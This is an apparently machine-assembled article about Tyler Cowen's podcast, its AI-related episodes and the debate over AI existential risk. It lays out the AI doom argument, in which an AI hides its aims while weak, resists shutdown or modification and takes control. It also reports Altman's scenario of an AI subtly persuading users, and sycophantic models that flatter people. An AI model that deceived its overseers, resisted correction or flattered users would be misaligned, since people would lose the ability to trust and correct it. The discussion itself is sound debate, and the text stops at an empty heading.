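# Conversations with Tyler: Tyler Cowen's podcast and its AI interviews

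## The podcast, its host and its AI guests

*Conversations with Tyler* is an interview podcast that the American economist Tyler Cowen has hosted since April 2015. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University in Virginia that promotes market-oriented ideas, produces the show. The guests are mostly historians, economists, writers, musicians and company founders, and many episodes have little to do with artificial intelligence (AI). But Cowen has interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, twice and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, once. He has said on the show and elsewhere that he doubts AI will destroy humanity, and people who fear that outcome have argued with him for years.

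Cowen was born in New Jersey in 1962 and earned his doctorate at Harvard under the game theorist Thomas Schelling. He holds a chair in economics at George Mason and is chairman of Mercatus, the organization behind the show. Since 2003 he and the economist Alex Tabarrok have written the blog *Marginal Revolution*. Two of his books are relevant to his view of AI. In *Average Is Over* (2013) he predicted that AI and automation would widen income inequality. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) he argued that sustained economic growth does most to improve human lives and should guide long-term policy. That argument implies that delaying a productive technology does serious harm.

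The investor Peter Thiel was the first guest, according to a Conversations with Tyler list for new listeners. Jeff Holmes, the lead producer, recalled in the retrospective episode (2025) that the show released "maybe four episodes" in its first year. The official schedule is now one episode every other Wednesday, but the show released 36 in 2025, the most in any year. The episode of November 25, 2026 was number 297.

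Listeners help fund Conversations with Tyler. The show notes include a request for donations to keep the podcast free of advertising, and Holmes read out the names of the larger donors at the end of 2025. According to the episode notes, the John Templeton Foundation supported seven episodes between November 2025 and July 2026, including an interview with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that deals partly with AI.

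Conversations with Tyler advertises "today's most underrated thinkers" on its home page, but its audience prefers famous ones. Altman's second interview was the most popular episode of 2025 by first-week podcast downloads, and Clark's came sixth, with Ezra Klein, Steven Pinker, David Brooks and Nate Silver in between. "There's market failure here," Cowen said when Holmes read him the ranking.

### The interview method

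Cowen prepares for a long time and asks the public for help. The scientist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Questions for Podcasts* that Cowen had invited suggestions for their upcoming interview. The recording starts with almost no small talk, and Cowen's first question is narrow and assumes the guest will follow. One early interview opened with a question about James II and William of Orange.

After that the subject changes often. In September 2026 Cowen talked to the journalist Annie Lowrey about her book on bureaucracy. According to the episode's timestamps, they discussed exotic pets, deserts and moss, brutalist architecture, and tattoos in a little over three minutes near the end. Cowen likes to ask whether a person or thing is overrated or underrated, and he usually closes by asking what the guest will do or learn next. Holmes said in the Conversations with Tyler retrospective that the podcast's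 title is something of a joke, since many episodes are "more like a grilling by Tyler".

A grilling in this sense is a run of hard questions that seldom becomes an argument. "Usually, you move on," Holmes told Cowen, while discussing an exception. Cowen had taken the psychologist Alison Gopnik to be denying that IQ is heritable and accused her of laboring under delusions. He explained that he would have let the point go with anyone else, but heredity and learning were her own field. He also argued with the China analyst Dan Wang for an hour and forty minutes, and spent much of the Lowrey interview making the case against her book. Still, when he and the journalist Jerusalem Demsas discussed three books as equals, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jerusalem Demsas on The Dispossessed, Gulliver's Travels, and Of Boys and Men* (2023), he announced that this time, unlike in other episodes,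 there would actually be a conversation with Tyler.

The method works best with specialists, because a guest who has spent decades on a topic can skip the introduction and start from what Cowen has already read. Holmes thought the strongest episodes of 2025 were those on a single subject, such as Saudi Arabia, Buddhism or the Great Depression, and Cowen said he learned more from preparing them. Cowen thinks few hosts copy him because the style requires a lifetime of reading and a host who is strong enough to be a guest but deferential enough to keep asking questions.

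Deference can leave a guest's reasons untested, though. In an interview recorded in April 2026 and released that August, the writer Luke Burgis told Cowen why he had declined to advise Anthropic on Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave. According to the timestamps, that part of the interview lasts one minute and 43 seconds. That is long enough for a listener to learn that Burgis declined and something of his reason, but hardly long enough for Cowen to test it. Such brevity may not matter much with Tudor history, but it matters more when two sides agree on the first few steps of an argument and disagree on a later one, because the discussion has to go on long enough to reach the disagreement.

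### Language models in the preparation

Cowen says that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, changed how he prepares for interviews. He gives the example of his interview with Donald Lopez, a scholar of Buddhism, released in November 2025. He read perhaps 30 books for it and asked GPT a great many questions, which he said saved him "a few hundred dollars and a lot of time". The preparation still took four or five months. He said the show could not have made as many episodes that year without such models.

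Holmes was less enthusiastic, and had just said that AI had not transformed production. It strips the ums and ahs from a recording somewhat better than before, but when he asks it for possible guests, it tends to name people who have already been on the show, or Oprah Winfrey. Both accounts can be true if AI helps with Cowen's reading and not with production. But the record of 36 episodes is weak evidence that it helps his reading, since Cowen had also promised at the end of 2024 to make more. Holmes also asked ChatGPT to answer a listener's question as Cowen would, about what would make the United States change course on tariffs. It gave ten reasons but missed Cowen's own answer, the Supreme Court case that had begun that day.

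In March 2023, Cowen interviewed GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which answered as the satirist Jonathan Swift. Marginal Revolution's *My Conversation with Jonathan GPT Swift* (2023) explains that Robin Currie of Mercatus voiced Swift for the recording after the transcript was made. Cowen listed the edits in the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan GPT Swift on Jonathan Swift* (2023). He and his team cut the phrase "As Jonathan Swift" from the start of many answers, removed closing summaries from some long ones, and dropped a few paragraphs where question and answer were both boring. He did not keep repeating prompts until he got an answer he liked.

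Cowen asks questions he might have asked a living Swift scholar, such as why a skeptic about doctrine supported a state church, what moved Swift from the Whigs to the Tories, and whether Swift thought the book-writing machine in *Gulliver's Travels* could ever exist. The answers are fluent and informed, but rather flat. Several are numbered lists, and the model drops the eighteenth-century perspective to remark on modern computers. It is also very agreeable, calling one of Cowen's observations perceptive, crediting him with "a keen understanding", and almost always accepting his premises.

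Economist Writing Every Day's *GPT showing off on Conversations with Tyler* (2023) compared the episode with the blog's earlier finding that ChatGPT cited economics papers that do not exist. In the blog's reading, Cowen wanted people to see the model's potential instead of its faults. The episode shows how well the model could stay in character as Swift throughout an interview. It is a poor test of accuracy, because listeners who do not know Swift's work cannot catch invented details.

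### The episodes on AI

The episodes below bear most directly on AI. The exact release dates are those in the show's feed.

| Release | Guest | What the episode has on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sam Altman | First appearance, largely on judging talent |
| March 29, 2023 | GPT-4 as Jonathan Swift | A language model takes the guest's chair |
| June 28, 2023 | Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | Legal liability for language models, money-making bots, which agency should regulate |
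| First half of 2025 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | The uneven spread of AI's effects |
| August 20, 2025 | David Brooks, columnist | Whether AI or novels persuade people more |
| November 5, 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Second appearance: OpenAI's growth, trust, persuasion by AI |
| November 26, 2025 | Cass Sunstein | Free-speech protection for AI, and trials run by AI |
| December 17, 2025 | Alison Gopnik | AI as a "cultural technology", closer to a library than to a mind |
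| January 7, 2026 | Brendan Foody, founder of Mercor | Hiring experts, including poets at $150 an hour, to train models |
| August 12, 2026 | Daron Acemoglu, economist | Why automation alone will not spread prosperity; "pro-worker" AI |
| August 19, 2026 | Luke Burgis | Declining to advise on Claude's constitution |
| September 23, 2026 | Gita Gopinath, economist | Whether AI will ease public debt or bring stagflation |
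| September 30, 2026 | Luis Garicano, economist | Why AI makes jobs messier and will not cause mass unemployment |
| November 11, 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | Mathematics after "proof scarcity" |
| November 25, 2026 | Moxie Marlinspike, creator of Signal | Whether AI could break cryptography; private AI chat |

By the timestamps, Acemoglu spent more than nineteen minutes on AI, Garicano nearly fourteen, Gopnik about ten and Tao less than eight. Most of the topics are ones an economist would pick: jobs, growth, debt, regulation and who gains. Marlinspike's interview comes closest to discussing an emergency. According to the notes in the Conversations with Tyler feed, it covers what the world should do if public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, stopped working with little warning. None of the episode descriptions in the table from Sunstein onward mentions human extinction.

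No leading advocate of the AI doom argument appears among the guests, as far as the show's published lists establish. That argument holds that AI more capable than people will probably pursue aims we did not intend, take control and cause human extinction. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The feed names the guests from September 2022 to October 2023 (Conversations with Tyler) and from June 2025 to November 11, 2026 (Conversations with Tyler), and they include neither Yudkowsky nor any comparable advocate. The evidence for other years is thinner because the official episode list, on Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike* page as it stood on December 3, 2026, mostly gives a teasing line instead of a name. None of those lines points to Yudkowsky or his argument.

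Cowen does discuss catastrophe on the podcast. In 2025 he interviewed Annie Jacobsen, who calls American nuclear doctrine madness, and a 2024 interview is titled *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility*. It is unclear why no AI doom advocate has been a guest. In the 2025 retrospective, a listener complained that Cowen and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz talk past each other. Cowen responded by calling for peer review and did not offer an interview.

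On his show, Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why each was wrong, according to the description of the episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Cowen's method is nearly the opposite. Most of his interviews last under an hour, and few stay with one objection until it is settled.

### The AI doom argument

Advocates word the argument in different ways, but it usually runs through these steps:

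1. Companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The last stretch could be quick, because AI that is good at AI research can help to build its own successor.
2. Its aims will probably differ from the ones its makers intended. Developers do not write a modern AI's aims into it line by line. They reward good behavior in training, and a system can behave well there for reasons that lead somewhere else once it has more power.
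3. Whatever its aims are, it will have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from shutting it down or changing it, since either would stop it from reaching them. It will also have reason to hide this while it is still weak.
4. In a contest with people, a superintelligence would win. People could not learn from the failure and try again.
5. An AI in control that did not care about people would put the world to its own uses, and humans would die, whether it set out to kill them or only took what they need to live.

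This is an argument about existential risk, a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is called their p(doom). The argument requires every step to come true, so its overall probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have come true. With five steps, giving each one 90 percent produces a total of about 59 percent, while giving each one 50 percent produces about 3 percent.

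The arithmetic can make disaster look too unlikely or too likely. Splitting a story into more steps makes it look less likely if one forgets that each step, if it happens, makes the next more probable. This chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to build weapons. But a vivid account of the ending can distract readers from an unlikely step in the middle. Someone can expect very powerful AI soon, as Cowen does, and still reach a low probability of disaster by doubting the second or fourth step.

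## What Sam Altman and Jack Clark said, and where Cowen disagreed

In his 2025 interviews with Jack Clark and Sam Altman, Cowen asked mostly about institutions, such as how fast an economy can absorb AI and what would keep competing companies careful. He asked neither of them for a p(doom), and nobody went through the AI doom argument step by step. Their answers are still relevant to the later steps of that argument, because they concern how much control people would keep over AI that did harm.

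Cowen interviewed Clark at Anthropic's office on March 28, 2025, and Conversations with Tyler (2025) released the interview on May 7. He interviewed Altman on October 17 at the Roots of Progress Institute's Progress Conference. His first interview with Altman, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), was mostly about startup founders. It also touched on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as good as human experts at most intellectual work.

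### Economic growth

In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Cowen asked Clark for his best estimate of US economic growth ten years out. Clark gave 3 percent a year as his pessimistic case and 5 percent as his optimistic one. Cowen said he hears forecasts of 20 or 30 percent all the time and finds them absurd. His best estimate is that AI will add half a percentage point a year, with 5 percent as his upper bound. He put average growth at 2.2 percent, so his estimate comes to about 2.7 percent, below Clark's pessimistic case. The table shows how large the economy would be if each rate held for a decade.

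| Forecast | Growth per year | Economy after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, as Cowen put it | 2.2% | 124 |
| Cowen's estimate with AI | 2.7% | 131 |
| Clark's pessimistic case | 3% | 134 |
| Clark's optimistic case, Cowen's upper bound | 5% | 163 |
| Forecasts Cowen called absurd | 20% to 30% | 619 to 1,379 |

Clark expects one part of the economy to grow extremely fast, but from a small base, while large parts such as healthcare change slowly. He is also skeptical about AI's move from software into the physical world, where small problems have added up to long delays, as with self-driving cars. He cited a recent paper on humanlike robot hands whose best success rate was 60 percent, which he considered too low for a household robot that would hold his baby. He said his forecast would be too low if AI could build and automate factories at a compounding rate. He put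 the chance that AI adds nothing to growth below 1 percent, because it is already so useful for coding.

Cowen's doubts are more about people than about machines. He had already published the half-point estimate and did not explain to Clark how he reached it, but his questions show where he expects the delay. He thinks most of the US government will adopt AI last, since parts of it still use software from the 1960s. Even if AI could replace half the education department's staff, someone would first have to hire people who could make the switch, and Cowen could not see who they would be or what wage would attract them. Clark thought governments might move faster than that and that large established companies might resist more. In his conversation with Altman, Cowen also raised housing, where land is scarce and the law restricts building. Altman agreed that AI has no direct way to make homes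 cheaper soon.

Cowen suggested that some of the delay might be desirable. He asked Clark how likely it was that new laws would protect half of today's jobs from AI, and whether that might be the best realistic outcome. People would still have somewhere to go in the morning while AI did the hard work, and this would make AI acceptable to them, much as a welfare state makes free trade acceptable. Clark thought a movement to freeze jobs was likely but doubted that the protected work would feel meaningful. Cowen replied that academia had already solved that problem, since professors take great pride in research that nobody reads.

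The evidence from 2026 does not yet show which forecast is right. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board found that AI had so far had a small effect on total US productivity growth (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI. But they think large and lasting effects are likely, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

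Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, estimates that AI would raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points if current uses take ten years to spread, more than three times Cowen's half point. He explained the estimate in June 2026, when he and Clark were guests on Bloomberg's podcast *Odd Lots*, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. His team estimated how much time Claude saves on each kind of task and added up the savings with a standard method that weights activities by their share of the economy. The estimate leaves out future improvements in AI, but it depends on an AI company's own figures for time saved, and McCrory called the signs of an effect in national statistics only suggestive.

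In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) argue against such growth at greater length than Cowen did on the show. They concede that standard growth theory allows an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove labor as a bottleneck. But an explosion would also require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If software becomes nearly free and people spend the savings on nursing or housing, growth depends on those sectors. This is a more exact version of Clark's point about healthcare. They consider 4 to 5 percent growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

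Anthropic, Clark's company, has now published a scenario with growth far above his 5 percent. *What will our economic future look like?*, a September 2026 model that Clark helped to direct, has three scenarios, in which US output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the middle one, the economy grows at twice its normal rate, which is within Clark's range. In the highest, growth reaches 15 percent a year, which would probably require AI that improves itself. Anthropic does not say how likely each scenario is.

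The data so far fit Cowen's half-point growth estimate, but they would also fit growth that starts slowly and later reaches Clark's range. Most of the forecasts are closer to Clark's. AI could also become very capable while growth stays slow. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and doubt only that output will follow so quickly. So a person can accept Cowen's estimate and still worry about what AI will be able to do.

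### Safety under competition

Cowen asked Clark how an AI company can behave better than its market requires. Cowen's former colleague, the economist Vernon Smith, had argued that a sector with about six competitors behaves much like a perfectly competitive one, and Cowen counted at least six firms making leading language models. In such a market, if a company spends more on good behavior than customers will pay for, it loses business to rivals that don't.

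Clark answered that AI companies' customers will change. He compared the companies to carmakers that have been selling to teenagers, who ask how fast the car goes and whether it comes in red. Now they are starting to sell to businesses that run fleets and ask about seat belts and accident rates. Cowen took this to work through the price of insurance, and Clark agreed that this was one way it could work. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for safer AI, and developers will compete to supply it.

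For that to work, the law has to make clear who pays, and Cowen pointed out that liability for AI is highly unclear. Clark had thought more about disclosure. There is no common standard for what companies must publish about their systems and how they make them, and he thought such a standard would affect both liability and corporate behavior.

Cowen was not persuaded. He said information helps people protect themselves but does little to prevent harm to others. People know a lot about global warming, he said, and most still eat meat. Clark replied that shared measurements can lead to policy, and that measuring carbon dioxide in the air had helped move large amounts of capital.

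Cowen's objection is good, and it also applies to the seat belts, which protect the person who buys the car. A company buying an AI system has much less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers unless the law makes it liable, and even then it can lose no more than it owns. But Cowen did not ask for stricter rules. In the same answer, he called himself "more inclined to be an accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI developed quickly because they expect its benefits to outweigh its harms. He said he definitely thinks they will, but gave no argument for it at that point.

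Clark said he swings between wanting institutions that can measure AI and respond to it, and thinking that companies should create benefits as fast as possible and let the system adapt. Cowen suspected that "we're stuck with the latter, even if we don't prefer it". He added that politicians say they dislike that course but don't act quickly to take another.

Clark was still using the car comparison in June 2026, when he told *Odd Lots* that Tesla makes a lot of money from a car that is both fast and safe. By then he also wanted the law eventually to require disclosure and, according to The Transcript Desk, supported outside tests of models for national-security dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, argues that the market does not punish AI that behaves in ways it shouldn't. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered people absurdly and became so popular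 that some users still demand its return. Its popularity is decent evidence about Clark's teenagers, but weaker evidence about the business customers on whom his argument depends.

Anthropic's own statements suggest that pressure from customers may not be enough to make AI companies cautious. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company said the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Anthropic would have less need of those conditions if it could rely on customers to reward caution.

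### The government as insurer

Cowen returned to insurance in the 2025 episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people are nervous about them even when they are safe, and asked whether AI companies would end up the same way. Altman expected the government to be the insurer of last resort, as it has been in financial crises, because AI will be so large, but he did not expect it to write the policies. Cowen accepted that role as inevitable but worried that the government would become the insurer of first resort, covering the risk from the start, which Altman said he didn't want either.

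Within weeks of the recording, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called for a federal "backstop" for the company's financing. Mowshowitz reported this in *AI 141 Give Us the Money*, adding that Friar then tried to retract the remark and said it had been taken out of context. He saw the idea as keeping gains private while taxpayers bear the losses. Her remark did not strictly contradict Altman's answer, because she was talking about OpenAI's financing and Cowen had asked about damage that AI does. Still, either arrangement would shift a company's risk to the public in advance, and Altman had just said that such things were a job for companies.

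Even last-resort government insurance is a problem for Clark's mechanism, because private premiums will not reflect the largest disasters if everyone expects the government to cover them. Those disasters matter most to people who fear AI.

### Agents, treaties and AI minds

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own. Cowen asked Clark to imagine that a philanthropist builds one, disavows ownership and sends it to Africa, where 98 percent of what it does helps people and some of the rest goes wrong. He asked whether anyone could sue it. Clark admitted that he was dodging the question because he had no answer. Cowen guessed that agents should have their own law, which AIs might write. He said an independent agent would need some capital behind it, or "it gets hunted down and shut off". He did not want a court to hold Anthropic liable 30 years later because somebody's agent descended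 from one of its systems.

Clark liked the idea of controlling the resources that AI agents use. But he warned that the agents might be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, in which case turning them off could be wrong.

Cowen's plan also needs someone who can shut the agent off. He raised that difficulty himself seven months later, when he asked Altman what to do about an agent that rents its computing from "a semi-rogue nation". Altman would leave most systems alone but require oversight for one that could copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts. For an agent beyond reach, he had only a "naive take", which was to deal urgently with people who do such things today. Cowen said the United States can't do much about North Korean cyberattacks, though he expected AI to improve defenses too. His plan is also in some tension with his interest in insurance,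 because a developer that is never liable for later versions of its systems has less reason to make them safe.

Cowen expects no meaningful international agreement on the hard parts of AI. Clark said he agreed 90 percent, but he could imagine something like a nonproliferation deal between the United States and China. Each government might go on developing dangerous capabilities in private, but both would keep them from the general public. They would check on each other and punish violations with tariffs or export limits, because mutual inspections are very hard between rivals. Cowen answered that even NAFTA, the North American trade deal and one of the easiest agreements, had not lasted. In June 2026, without any such deal, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to block foreign access to its two leading models, according to Odd Lots.

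Cowen is fairly relaxed about states handing decisions to AI. He described a Peru whose schools, pensions and defense run on American systems, perhaps with Peruvian accents and flags to disguise the dependence. "To me, it seems that world actually is better," he said, though he was not sure people want it. Clark thought governments would still be responsible for building their people's values into the systems.

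Cowen and Clark disagreed most plainly about consciousness. Cowen said he thought Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was crazy to believe that today's AIs are conscious. Clark said he agonizes about the question and fears that people may turn out to have been bystanders to a great crime. At Anthropic, he compares experiments on AI to experiments on potatoes and monkeys. "I think we're still in the potato regime," he said, but he expects AI to cross a line after which people owe it more. He likened today's models to a tongue without a brain, which responds to stimuli in complicated ways but has no lasting sense of self.

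### Altman's forecasts

Altman told Cowen it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen assumed he meant parts of the company, but Altman said he meant all of it. Altman said he asks himself what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and uses the answer to plan the organization. He said he might stay on as the company's public face. He thought AI would mostly run a significant division within a "small single-digit number of years", but that people would take longer to trust it.

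Cowen predicted that billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI would exist in about two and a half years (spring 2028). He had previously thought it would take one year, and said he had become more pessimistic about the humans, not the AI.

It is too early to judge either forecast, but AI has quickly taken over one kind of work, coding. In March 2025 Clark said Anthropic was on the way to having Claude do most of its coding. According to The Transcript Desk, he said in June 2026 that the company's engineers were writing about eight times as much code that year as they had from 2021 through 2024, and that some colleagues had stopped programming and only instructed Claude's agents. People still direct that work, so it falls well short of an AI-run division.

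Altman also thought there was a chance that GPT-6 would do for science what the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had done for conversation. GPT-5 had shown only "tiny glimmers" of new science, and he said labs would not have its successor in 2025. The evidence from 2026 fits his expectation about science, though it is not specific to GPT-6. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research directly, citing as one example OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

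### Existential risk in the Altman interview

Mowshowitz opened his commentary, *On Sam Altman's Second Conversation with Tyler Cowen*, by objecting that Cowen and Altman kept to an unstated understanding throughout the interview that "no one is to mention existential risk" or the likely transformation of the world. He asked readers to add "assuming normality" to each of his own comments.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Near the end, Altman named AI that deliberately takes over the world as one of the two standard safety worries. He then raised his own worry, that AI could take over accidentally through persuasion. Mowshowitz knew this, since he reproduced the exchange at length. Altman also said nobody knows how far AI can go past human intelligence, and he thought the social contract might have to change significantly, so he wasn't describing a normal future.

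But Mowshowitz is right about how the conversation went. Cowen replied to the takeover remark with two sentences about persuasion and moved to his last question, without asking how likely a deliberate takeover was or what OpenAI would do about it. Altman then described a superintelligence that is ready to launch, when someone has to type in the first prompt. In his story it has passed its safety tests and people can still supervise it, so he was assuming what advocates of the AI doom argument doubt. Cowen asked only whether Altman had an answer yet, and Altman did not.

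Something similar happened with Clark, who mentioned "bone-chilling safety problems" with paying AIs in computing power and then suggested putting them aside. Cowen did not go back to them. On *Odd Lots* the following year, the host Joe Weisenthal asked Clark whether he saw a reasonable probability that badly trained AI would kill every human. Clark said no, but added that if dangerous behavior in tests rose sharply as models became more intelligent, the world would need the option to slow down or stop. His main fear was that people would mishandle AI so badly that they lost its benefits, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. Weisenthal then asked whether part of Clark's work was still about preventing an AI from killing everyone, and Clark said yes.

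## Why Cowen doubts the case for AI catastrophe

Cowen told Jon Baskin, in an interview for the magazine *The Point* excerpted in the Book Haven blog's post *Tyler Cowen*, that he had never been convinced AI would rise up and destroy the world, but he doesn't claim that it could never cause a catastrophe. He set out his reasons at length in an essay on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He makes less of the case on the show, mainly in his remarks to Altman and Clark and in a 2018 episode about the distant future. Some of his reasons concern how likely a catastrophe is, while others concern what anyone could do about it and would still apply if the danger were considerable.

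### The argument from unpredictability

Cowen (2023) begins *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press reprint of the March essay, by arguing that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble outside history. Their country has dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no technology has radically changed their lives. He writes that AI will end this technological calm, and that the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end the dominance and safety.

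Cowen's main example of a radical technology is the printing press. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and it may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody had any real idea of this at the start. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such a technology, though imperfectly, but that no one, including Yudkowsky and Altman, is good at predicting the medium or long term. Even so, he would choose the printing press again without hesitation.

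Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", because "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction a distant possibility, but thinks the same of every other future described in detail. He therefore declines to argue with the worriers on their own terms, since doing so would concede that such futures are foreseeable.

Cowen also offers an explanation for why intelligent people talk themselves into pessimism. He argues that destroying things is easier than creating them, and easier to describe. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will find it harder and harder to see how a changed society would hold together, while the story in which everything blows up stays simple. Cowen therefore expects them to grow gloomier the longer they argue. At some point, he writes, one's "inner Hayekian" has to step in, meaning the part of a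 person that has learned from the economist Friedrich Hayek how little anyone can know about a complex society.

Despite these doubts, Cowen supports safety research on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program.

The point about pessimism is the most useful part of the essay because it explains how a group of careful people could reach a wrong conclusion together without any one step looking foolish. But Cowen doesn't keep to his agnosticism. He predicts early in the essay that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-range forecast he says no one is good at making. He could defend the prediction by pointing to how well earlier technologies turned out, but then he would be accepting the past as evidence about AI, and people who worry about AI could offer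 evidence too.

### Replies to the essay

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander also expected people to survive, since he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent. But he objected to Cowen's reasoning, and considered three interpretations of it.

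Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume AI won't either unless there is strong evidence that it will. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no track record to judge it by, and they would not be reassured. They can try using the record of other kinds of events, but they will disagree about which kind to use. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since farming began. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, and he says the new species wiped out the old one each time.

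Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and if someone lists a hundred such stories, the one in which they kill everyone seems to have a 1 percent chance. Alexander points out that a person could lower this estimate further just by inventing more stories. The method works only if all the stories are equally likely and equally specific, which isn't guaranteed.

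Finally, Alexander guessed that Cowen treats anything unproven as having no chance of happening. He compared this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when, he said, doctors took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

The objection about counting stories succeeds against one important step in the essay. Extinction is an outcome that many different scenarios share, whereas a particular war or a particular machine's plan is a specific scenario. Each ticket in a lottery is very unlikely to win, but a family's chance of winning also depends on how many tickets it holds. Cowen needs a reason to think that the combined probability of the scenarios ending in extinction is very low, and he doesn't give one in the essay.

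But Alexander doesn't answer the whole argument. Cowen concludes that people "should take the plunge", not that everything will be fine, and he warns that there will be many bad disruptions. He argues for this in several paragraphs about war, rivalry and the end of the old stability. Alexander quotes the text before and after those paragraphs but omits them, and a person could accept Alexander's 33 percent and still agree with them. Alexander also quotes Cowen's explanation of why worriers grow gloomier but doesn't comment on it.

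Alexander's own rule, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, is also flawed. Applied to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", it gives a total of 150 percent, although at most one of the three can be true. So total uncertainty doesn't justify either a high or a low probability of catastrophe.

Mowshowitz replied to the essay almost line by line, including the parts that Alexander skipped. He agrees with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology and about the AI of 2023. He disagrees about AI that is smarter and faster than people and can copy itself, because he doesn't regard that as a tool. He argues that somebody will give such a system a goal, and that taking control will usually be the surest way to reach it. He thinks this holds whatever the details are. In his analogy, someone at the discovery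 of fire couldn't have foreseen the steam engine, but could have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals.

Mowshowitz argues that uncertainty about the future makes a bad outcome for people more likely, because most of the ways the world could be arranged have no humans in them. A future that goes well is therefore the specific scenario that needs explaining. Cowen reasons from the record of inventions, which people have mostly survived, while Mowshowitz reasons from what happens to the weaker party when something more capable arrives.

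Agnosticism gives no reason to choose one of these starting points over the other. Mowshowitz's also has a problem, because developers don't pick an AI's aims at random from all possible aims. They train it on human writing and reward behavior they like. The second step of the AI doom argument is about whether that works well enough. Answering that requires evidence about how AI systems behave, which Cowen doesn't discuss in his essay.

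### Persuasion

Cowen did respond to one route to disaster on the show. Near the end of his second interview, Altman described a takeover that nobody intends, not even the AI. In his scenario, much of the world talks to a single model that keeps learning from those conversations. As it learns, it picks up a belief or a habit of thought, and it "subtly convinces you of something". Altman distinguished this from the few users a chatbot might push into a psychotic episode, a problem he thinks OpenAI can manage. He recalled being warned that people who think propaganda doesn't work on them just haven't met the right kind yet.

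Cowen answered that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and that he worries about this less than many of his friends in AI do. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

Teaching gives a professor experience of persuasion, but it differs from Altman's case. Students know what a professor is trying to do, they see him for only a few hours a week, and another professor may tell them the opposite. Altman told Cowen that about 10 percent of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and guessed that 30 percent might a year later. Slight nudges from thousands of teachers will mostly cancel out, whereas one model's nudges all go the same way. In an election that would have split 51 to 49, moving two voters in every hundred from the larger side to the smaller reverses the result, even if the other 98 don't change their minds.

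Cowen had given an example earlier in the conversation. On a summer trip through France and Spain, he and his wife used GPT-5 to find every hotel but the first and almost every meal. Altman worried about influence that people don't resist because they don't notice it, and a traveler who trusts GPT-5's answers is closer to that than a student in a lecture hall is, though Cowen was asking about things on which he had no strong opinion, which is far from having his politics changed. Altman also said that people had consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from a big technology company, even when it made far more errors.

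Cowen's reply is a better answer to the fear that an AI will talk whole populations into obeying it than to the fear of a deliberate takeover. For a takeover, an AI might need to persuade only a few people with access to the right systems, and the average person's stubbornness wouldn't help if the AI could choose whom to approach.

### How much the distant future matters

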